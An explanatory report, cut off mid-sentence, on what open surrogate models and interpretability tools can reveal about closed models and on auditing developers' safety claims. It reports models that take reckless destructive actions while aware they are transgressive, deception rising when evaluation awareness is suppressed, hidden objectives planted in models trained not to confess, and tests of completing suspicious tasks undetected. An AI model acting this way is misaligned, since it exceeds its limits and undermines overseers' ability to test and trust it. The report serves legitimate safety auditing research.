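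Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that most of the latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in every training run, but some narrower political ones did not. Llama may also represent a concept in some other way even if it lacks a matching direction. But the examples that held up concern refusals and political answers, which people often want to examine in a closed model, and a surrogate from another developer could miss them entirely.

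Other researchers compare whole activation spaces. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. If so, better open models should make better surrogates for closed ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the evidence. It argues, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), that model size and the way researchers combine layers can inflate similarity scores. After a correction, larger models still agree more about which items are close neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

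*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is less encouraging about using open models to study how closed ones make decisions. It found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters converge mainly in how they process their input, not in the later computation that leads to an answer. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.86 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.61 for trained models, so some of the resemblance must come from similar architecture instead of anything the models learned.

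### Three kinds of claim

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, criticises treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. When an open model stands in for a closed one, it helps to separate the claims that a method works, that a type of mechanism exists, and that a particular model has a particular mechanism now. The copyright latent in gpt-oss-20b can illustrate all three.

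Surrogates are most useful for testing methods. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found a copyright latent in gpt-oss-20b that they did not know about in advance, which is good evidence that a crosscoder can find behaviour nobody was looking for. Failure on open models is a reason to distrust a method on closed ones until someone has tested it there. Success is less conclusive, because a method's error rate may change on a larger or differently trained model. For example, a probe that catches 95% of lies in Gemma might catch far fewer in Gemini.

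A single open model is also enough to establish that a type of mechanism exists. The work on gpt-oss-20b showed, without access to ChatGPT, that a language model can have a separate latent for copyright refusals. Showing that such latents are common is harder and requires evidence from several model families. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings should carry over between models, and proposes features that might predict which ones do.

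Without such a theory, superficial similarities between models can mislead researchers. GPT-2 Small has a well-known circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence. The circuit is made of attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) with recognisable patterns. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the same types of head in three other models, each using about a billion parameters per token. As its title indicates, a head can have the expected pattern without playing a causal role in the task.

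Studying an open surrogate can't establish that a particular closed model currently has a given mechanism. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-20b and the models behind ChatGPT, which makes a similar copyright latent in ChatGPT plausible, but only someone with access to ChatGPT's activations could find it. Even within a single open model, a mechanism found on one version of a task may not hold for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one version of a task carried over to other versions, and they did so in fewer than half of the pairs.

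Open models can still suggest what to look for in a closed model. If a mechanism found in an open model should produce visible behaviour, outsiders can test for that behaviour through the closed model's API, as they did with the attacks that carried over from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2. Such a test can confirm that the behaviour occurs, but not that the same mechanism causes it.

### What a surrogate leaves out

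Open and closed models can differ greatly even when they are the same size. One difference is post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Chlenski and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of several Qwen models on BoolQ. The log-odds for true and false questions moved further apart as the chat models grew, but stayed near zero in the pretrained models at every size. The signal that makes two models look similar on this test therefore comes largely from post-training, which each developer does in its own way and mostly in private.

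The same system prompt can also affect models differently. On 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives and measured how each one shifted the log-odds. On average, the shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variation in another's. The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although they come from the same company and their log-odds had an r² of 0.84 under these prompts. A prompt optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4 percentage points on average. Researchers who test a closed product's system prompt on an open model may therefore learn little about its effect on the product.

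Closed models can also change without notice. Chlenski and colleagues ran the BoolQ test on Gemini five times and got identical results each time, but those results correlated at only 0.93 with those from two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.95 between repeated runs and 0.89 with the earlier results. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a surrogate that researchers have checked against a closed model may need checking again after an update.

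Evidence is scarcest for the ways people use the most capable models. *Surrogate Fidelity* covers classification questions with one-word answers, not long replies, chains of thought or tool use. When models search the web and run code, they act on what those tools return, so two models could see different text after a few steps, and comparing the effects of sentence deletions would no longer make sense. None of the closed models in the study is at the current frontier, and the largest surrogate with recorded activations has 14 billion parameters. Larger open models such as Kimi K3 might be better surrogates, but that is untested.

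The most direct test would be to train a crosscoder on an open model and a closed one together. Google could do this with Gemma and Gemini, and OpenAI with gpt-oss-20b and a model behind ChatGPT, because each company can access the activations of both its models. Neither seems to have published such a comparison.

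## What outsiders can check in a developer's interpretability claims

Outsiders can't establish what happens inside a particular closed model by studying a surrogate, so they depend on what the developer reports and how much of the evidence it releases.

### From research papers to system cards

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of dictionaries it had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million latents. Readers could browse text that activated selected latents. For a short time anyone could also chat with a version of Claude in which Anthropic had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Outsiders could therefore see the effect of one latent in a closed model, but they couldn't choose another latent or inspect the activations. The following month OpenAI published its study of GPT-4, which used a dictionary of 16 million latents.

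In 2025 Anthropic used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents related to Texas contributed to its answer, Austin. The researchers wrote that their circuit-tracing graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without that figure, readers of the published graphs would probably have guessed a much higher success rate.

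| Study | What outsiders could use | What stayed with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Examples for selected latents, and a brief public demo | The dictionaries and the activations |
| Dictionary for GPT-4 (2024) | Training code, dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, and examples for some GPT-4 latents | The GPT-4 dictionary and the activations |
| Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | The method, example graphs, and a library for open models | The transcoders and the activations |
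| Natural language autoencoders on Claude (2026) | Code, and demos for a Llama and a Gemma model | The versions trained on Claude |

OpenAI researchers later used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4o to study why training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it misbehave more widely. Google DeepMind researchers have described probes that detect misuse from Gemini's activations.

Anthropic now also reports on model internals in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) devotes more than 20 pages to white-box investigations. Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different points in training. It also suppressed representations of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, and measured the effect on the model's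 behaviour. Some of these tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave without being caught.

Such experiments are meant to show whether good test results would carry over to ordinary use. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic audit mentioned evaluation, according to the technology site allthings.how. Yet when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic disclosed this result but released the model before fully resolving it.

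The methods have become more varied. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used attribution graphs, SAE latents and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE that Anthropic trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through that model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which latents most influenced the output.

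Anthropic also used the latents while training Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, from the same notes, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from training and checked them for latents related to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task). This could help Anthropic find a problem nobody had thought to test for.

Some claims concern how Claude works in general. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a "global workspace" in language models. noze's *Claude's J-space* explains that Anthropic reported finding a small part of Claude's internal activity, the J-space, that holds concepts the model can report and reuse. About 90% of the computation runs automatically outside it. Anthropic reads the J-space with a tool called the J-lens and presents the result as being about which information the model can access,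 not about consciousness.

### What it would take to check one claim

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic concludes from its interpretability analyses that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". If this is right, telling the model more clearly what is forbidden may not solve the problem, because it already represents these actions as forbidden.

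Suppose the evidence is a set of SAE latents, as it partly was for Mythos Preview. A reader would need the following to verify the claim:

| What the reader needs | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The dictionary, with its layer, width and training text | Whether the latents respond to what their labels describe, and whether they reappear in a retrained dictionary |
| The selection rule | Whether researchers chose the latents before or after seeing which ones were active |
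| The prompts and transcripts | What counted as a transgressive action, and whether the published examples are typical |
| The failed searches | How many latents, layers and methods gave no result or pointed the other way |
| The effect sizes | How often the latents were active, and how much the model's behaviour changed when researchers suppressed them |
| The baselines | Whether the same latents are active when the model does something similar with permission |

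The selection rule and the failed searches matter because a large dictionary can produce many matches by chance. Suppose researchers compare transgressive actions with ordinary ones, using a dictionary of a million latents and a statistical test that an unrelated latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Even if all the latents are unrelated to the difference, about 1,000 will pass. If 5,000 of the million have labels about guilt, rules or wrongdoing, about five of those will pass. A report that showed only these five would look convincing. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the latents first and then testing them on new transcripts.

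Baselines can change the meaning of a large effect. Imagine that a latent labelled "wrongdoing" is active in 160 of 200 cases where the model deletes files without permission. That is 80%, which seems like strong evidence. But if the latent is also active in 150 of 200 cases where the user asked for the deletion, the ratio between the two rates is

0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 1.07

and the latent barely distinguishes the two situations. It may simply respond to deletion commands. If it is active in only 10 of the 200 permitted cases, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. This would be good evidence that the model represents the difference. Researchers would still have to suppress the latent to find out whether the model uses that information when it decides what to do.

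An experiment that suppresses a latent also needs a baseline, because any large change to a model's activations can make it behave oddly. If suppressing evaluation awareness raised deception from 2% to 8% of transcripts, and suppressing an unrelated direction by the same amount raised it to 7%, most of the increase would not be specific to evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into text. In a blackmail test described in Anthropic's post on the method, Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the translated activations indicated that it suspected so. The method found such suspicions in evaluation transcripts even when Claude almost never voiced them, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The published figure for real conversations is a useful baseline because it shows that the method does not find suspicion everywhere.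 The translations can still be wrong in individual cases, and *White-Box Interpretability* lists invented explanations as a risk.

Readers also need to know how much of the evidence comes from the developer's other models. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same problem could affect labels if one Claude model writes them and another scores them. The post argues that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, though it praises the card's honesty about its limits and doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

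A developer could publish most of the items in the table without releasing a model's weights. The test prompts are harder to publish because future models may encounter them in training. Even with these items published, outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's numbers. They could spot a missing baseline or an incorrect calculation, but they couldn't tell if a recorded activation was false.

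Many public claims are hard to check even when checking them doesn't require access to a model's activations. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper by Chaudhury at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly from the information released with them. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the developer's test conditions.

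In the abstract, Chaudhury refers to claims about performance, safety and reliability but doesn't mention interpretability, so the 21% is not a success rate for claims about a model's internals. Those claims may well be harder to verify, because a reader with a complete description of the procedure still can't record the activations.

### Why good scores need a baseline

Developers often support the feature dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by reporting scores for its reconstructions and labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

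They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the ordinary model and on three versions with random weights. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar scale. In the second, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. The third was the Pythia model saved before training began. None of these random versions had learned to process language.

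Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. They had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels and score them with fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. In many settings, the latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar. The gap in label scores was smaller for larger models.

A random model can produce latents like these because a token such as "bank" still enters the model as the same list of numbers every time it appears, and random layers preserve much of what distinguishes it from other tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on "bank". The label "the word 'bank'" will get an excellent score, although it doesn't describe any computation the model learned. As a control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and the label scores fell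 close to chance.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy of the latent is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, where researchers would expect more abstract latents. It stayed low in the random models. Low entropy suggests that a latent may only detect particular words, but high entropy does not prove that it represents an abstract concept, since the control also had high entropy.

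For the claim about Mythos 5, the label's score alone would not show whether a latent labelled "wrongdoing" is active mainly on words such as "sorry" and "unauthorised", or also on destructive commands that contain no such words. A measured effect on behaviour is less vulnerable to the objection, because a random model produces only nonsense and has no deceptive or honest behaviour to change.

The result does not show that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless. The largest model Heap and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion parameters, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and models trained on chess found clear differences between trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting a random baseline, which a developer could do for a closed model without revealing its weights.

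### Replication on open models

Outsiders can use Anthropic's circuit-tracing library to test whether the method gives similar results on open models. Arora and colleagues traced a multi-step question in Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of transcoder latents. The question has the same form as Anthropic's, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Llama also identified the state as an intermediate step, so the result doesn't depend on one tool.

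The replication in Llama makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more plausible, because the intermediate step is now less likely to be an artefact of transcoders or a peculiarity of one model. But Llama could take this step even if Haiku did not, so the replication can't confirm the graph that Anthropic published. A replication on chosen examples also can't show how often circuit tracing fails on Haiku, for which readers have only Anthropic's estimate of about a quarter.

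Outsiders can likewise check only part of the workspace result. A researcher could use a tool like the J-lens on an open model such as Kimi K3 to look for a small space that holds the concepts the model can report. A convincing test would also remove a concept from that space and check that the model stops reporting it but can still do tasks that don't depend on reporting. Success would show that Claude is not the only model with such a space. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Kimi might differ from Claude. Checking the figure of about 90% for Claude's automatic computation requires access to Claude.

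Replications are less useful for checking system cards, which contain more claims about a single model at a particular time, such as what Mythos 5 represents while it deletes a file.

### Packaging the evidence

One possible remedy is to give reviewers selected evidence from a model's internals in a standard form. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how packages of such evidence affect written audits. The packages contained numbered entries, each with a source and a caveat, so that a reviewer could trace every claim in an audit to its evidence.

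The experiment used 60 passages from laws and policy documents on AI. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, acted as the auditor and wrote a report on each passage, on points such as who has a duty and what it is. The internal evidence came from another open model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passage. This evidence included SAE latents with their labels, tokens decoded from Gemma's intermediate layers, the effects of steering, and short descriptions of activations. Yoo varied the evidence while keeping the passage, instructions and auditor the same.

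Human reviewers first wrote their own account of each passage. They then scored the reports from 1 to 5, where a high score is good except for misuse of evidence:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage's text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
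| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and less well grounded. Combined with notes on the text, it made them slightly more useful, but misuse was higher than with the notes alone in all 60 cases. The combined package also had about 23 entries, compared with three, so the gain may have come partly from having more material.

Yoo also gave the auditor internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. The auditor did not know this and cited an average of 9.65 entries per report, almost as many as the 10.13 it cited when the evidence was relevant. It used 96% of the irrelevant SAE entries. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was mostly correct about the passage but seriously misused the internal evidence. Only three of those 39 reports contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

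The labels seem to have been attractive because they were easy to read. In a separate experiment, Yoo copied activations between runs of Gemma to find which ones affected its answers to simple questions about the passages. For questions about whether something was required or permitted, activations at the last token had a measurable effect in two neighbouring layers. For questions about who held authority, no layer passed the test. Rewording the prompt also changed the results. The reports drew on a much wider range of internal evidence than this experiment supports.

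The study is a weak test of white-box audits in general. Its auditor was a small language model that could answer the questions by reading the passage, so internal evidence had little to add. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have no text that contains the answer. The failure with irrelevant evidence is still a good reason to read system cards cautiously, because a plausible label can make an unsupported conclusion look well documented. Developers could test their reviewers the same way, by including some evidence from the wrong case and counting how many reviewers notice.

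A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the entries in a package, but only someone with access to the model can confirm that the entries are accurate and that the developer didn't leave out any that count against the conclusion.

### What METR's reviews could establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished information. These reviews indicate how much an outsider can establish by reading confidential documents and questioning staff.

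In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's list of the evidence includes tests of capabilities, alignment audits and observations of deployed models, but has no separate category for interpretability.

METR's questions nevertheless led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that it put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR could not directly verify some other claims, such as the estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

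In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, in two versions that correspond to successive drafts of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had based its case on four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates them as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
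| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

Interpretability appears only in the second claim, as one part of an assessment that also included simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. METR accepted that this assessment found no dangerous goals, but was much less sure that the assessment would have found them if they existed.

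The difference can be put in numbers. Let q be the probability, before the assessment, that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and s the probability that the assessment detects such a goal. If it never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

With q at 5% and s at 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.5%, but with s at 20% it lowers it only to about 4%. These values are illustrations, and neither Anthropic nor METR gives a figure for s. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about s, the sensitivity. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised the test scenarios as artificial, and it noted that the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour.

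METR did not report repeating any of Anthropic's interpretability experiments. It had the unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, public evidence and its own tests of the model. With these, METR could assess whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether a particular latent had the meaning Anthropic gave it.

Private answers sometimes changed METR's opinion of the evidence. For example, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. Readers of the public report had no reason to make either adjustment.

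METR concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Observed behaviour also seems to have mattered a good deal in a later risk assessment. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

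Evaluation awareness remains a problem for these assessments. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. Evidence from model internals is therefore most needed where Anthropic admits that its measurements are uncertain. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic investigate how often models recognise tests and how this affects their behaviour.

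Outside review has also led to open disagreement with Anthropic. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the section's conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it provides little evidence about the overall risk. METR could assess the survey by examining the questions and the number of respondents. To challenge a claim about activations in the same way, a reviewer would need the recorded activations or permission to repeat the experiment.

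METR's *Updates* lists two further reviews, from October and November 2026, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR has since studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with deeper access than in its earlier reviews (a later section describes the terms). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted, so on those points the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's data.

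## How much access to internals adds to an audit

METR could not measure how much more it would have learned from Claude's activations, because nobody knows for certain whether Claude has a hidden goal. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden goal or habit into a model. They can then give groups of auditors different kinds of access and count how often each group finds it.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

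The best-known experiment of this kind is a game that Anthropic researchers described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the objective reward-model sycophancy. Teams that did not know the objective had to find it, and three of the four did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

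Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could use only an API did not. Szablewski and colleagues partly credit SAEs, because teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents.

The game's results support deeper access, but they can't show how much the activations contributed. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, which a developer could grant without giving anyone the weights. The data may also have been the teams' most revealing resource, because searching it could turn up text about the objective. To isolate the value of SAEs, the organisers would have needed one team with the data but no SAEs, and another with SAEs but no data.

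Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team.

Researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic post from July 2025, describes an agent that had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel with the same access and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

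### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A result from one model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering its users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour through either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 documents that describe it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

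An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten possible behaviours at the end of a run, and the run was a success if one of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its three best tools did not use the model's internals at all:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue a raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
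| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

For these results, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

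These tools count as black-box because they only send and read text, but an ordinary chat service may not offer them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) calls sampling from a partly written user turn a "non-standard" form of black-box access. Auditors may therefore need the developer's help to use the most successful tools in AuditBench, though they would not need to see activations.

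The value of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. They tested SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the tokens they would produce at the end. On average, these tools changed the success rate as follows:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
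|---|---|---|
| From documents | From 40.2% to 46.9% | 3.5 points lower than chat alone |
| From conversations | Almost no change | 3.8 points lower than chat alone |

The tools helped with the easiest models and slightly worsened results with the hardest. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty worsened results the most, cutting the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

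SAEs did make a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight of 16 with SAEs. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to question the model about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the text-based tools.

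In another case the SAE evidence was good but the agent did not use it well. The model that faked programming solutions had active latents with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A human expert, or a more capable agent than Haiku, might have used the same latents better, so the low score for SAEs partly reflects the investigator.

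### When a model won't explain itself

If a model describes its own behaviour accurately, an auditor doesn't need to look inside it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests of interpretability tools ignore this possibility, so a tool may seem to help when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model.

To control for this, they trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model uses ten facts about its situation to decide whether to break a safety policy. A rule might depend on only three of them, such as whether logging is off, oversight is low and the risk is above a threshold. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and some received no training in explanation.

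The auditor was a pair of language models. It saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, then tried to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives its average accuracy, with a margin of error of about two percentage points:

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
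| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance scores from gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents and labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's own explanation was true, it was the most useful aid to the auditor. When the explanation was false or missing, the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision. SAE latents and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

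Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the decisions and explanations. Even for an auditor who makes perfect use of it,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

with I in nats, a unit in which a completely unpredictable yes-or-no answer contains about 0.69. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the model has already said, I is zero and the gain is zero too, however much of the model's interior the tool displays.

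The researchers then looked at what each tool's scores depended on. With the gradient methods, a fact's score depended largely on whether it was part of the hidden rule, while with the logit lens it depended mostly on which fact it was, because a model represents the colour of a car whether or not colour affects its decision. Labelling a latent differs from testing whether the model uses it in the same way. Scores from the gradient methods separated the facts in the rule from the others fairly well (above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while those from SAEs did no better than chance.

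The gains from gradients were still modest. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to increase them, but its 78 variants added only one or two points. Relevance patching helped more when the auditor had three sample decisions instead of ten, raising accuracy by about 10 points.

### How realistic the test models are

All these results depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues taught small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirks far more easily in some models than in others, and no simple rule about the training method explained the difference.

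The models tended to be harder to interpret when the researchers put the quirk in the original training data instead of adding it afterwards. They were harder still when a model learned it by imitating another model's answers. Both methods are arguably closer to how a real model would acquire an unwanted behaviour. Most benchmarks add the behaviour after the original training, so they may overstate how well white-box tools would work on a commercial model.

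Careless training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some of the *Pando* models had lost much of their ability to chat and reason normally. They retrained 80 of them more gently with the same hidden rules. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so its poor score in *Pando* may partly reflect damage to the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this link is a correlation, and they report it for the logit lens, not for SAEs.

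One test used 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An agent could question the model and use some of its limited turns on SAE latents, honesty steering or the Jacobian lens, the tool Anthropic used to study Claude's J-space. All three tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made its results worse for a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. The racial bias was also the one auditors found most often, so it is not clear that the tools helped most in the hardest audits.

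Black-box audits were more successful on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). This fits *Pando*, which found that access to internals added little when the model was open about its reasons.

### Trading access for data and computing

Developers are reluctant to give access to activations, so it would be useful to know whether an auditor could make up for not having it with something else. Goyal and colleagues trained probes at every combination of three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe used for the audit. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

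The lowest level on their scale of access is the model's answer alone. The next adds probabilities or a raw score, and each further level adds the activations of another layer, starting with those nearest the output.

The results can be drawn as contour lines, or level curves, each joining combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. Where a line slopes, an auditor can replace some of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource makes no difference.

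Lie detection provides a simple example. The figures below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor who needs a score of 0.90 can reach it with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, or with activations and 100 transcripts, which is more than enough. An auditor who needs 0.95 must have activations, because even the largest number of transcripts in the study was not enough without them.

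#### Fairness

The first of the three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average for group 1 − average for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. More queries reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

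This is what one would expect, since the gap is defined by the model's outputs. Suppose each group receives a positive prediction about half the time, and an auditor sends n queries, half for each group. The standard error of the simplest estimate is then

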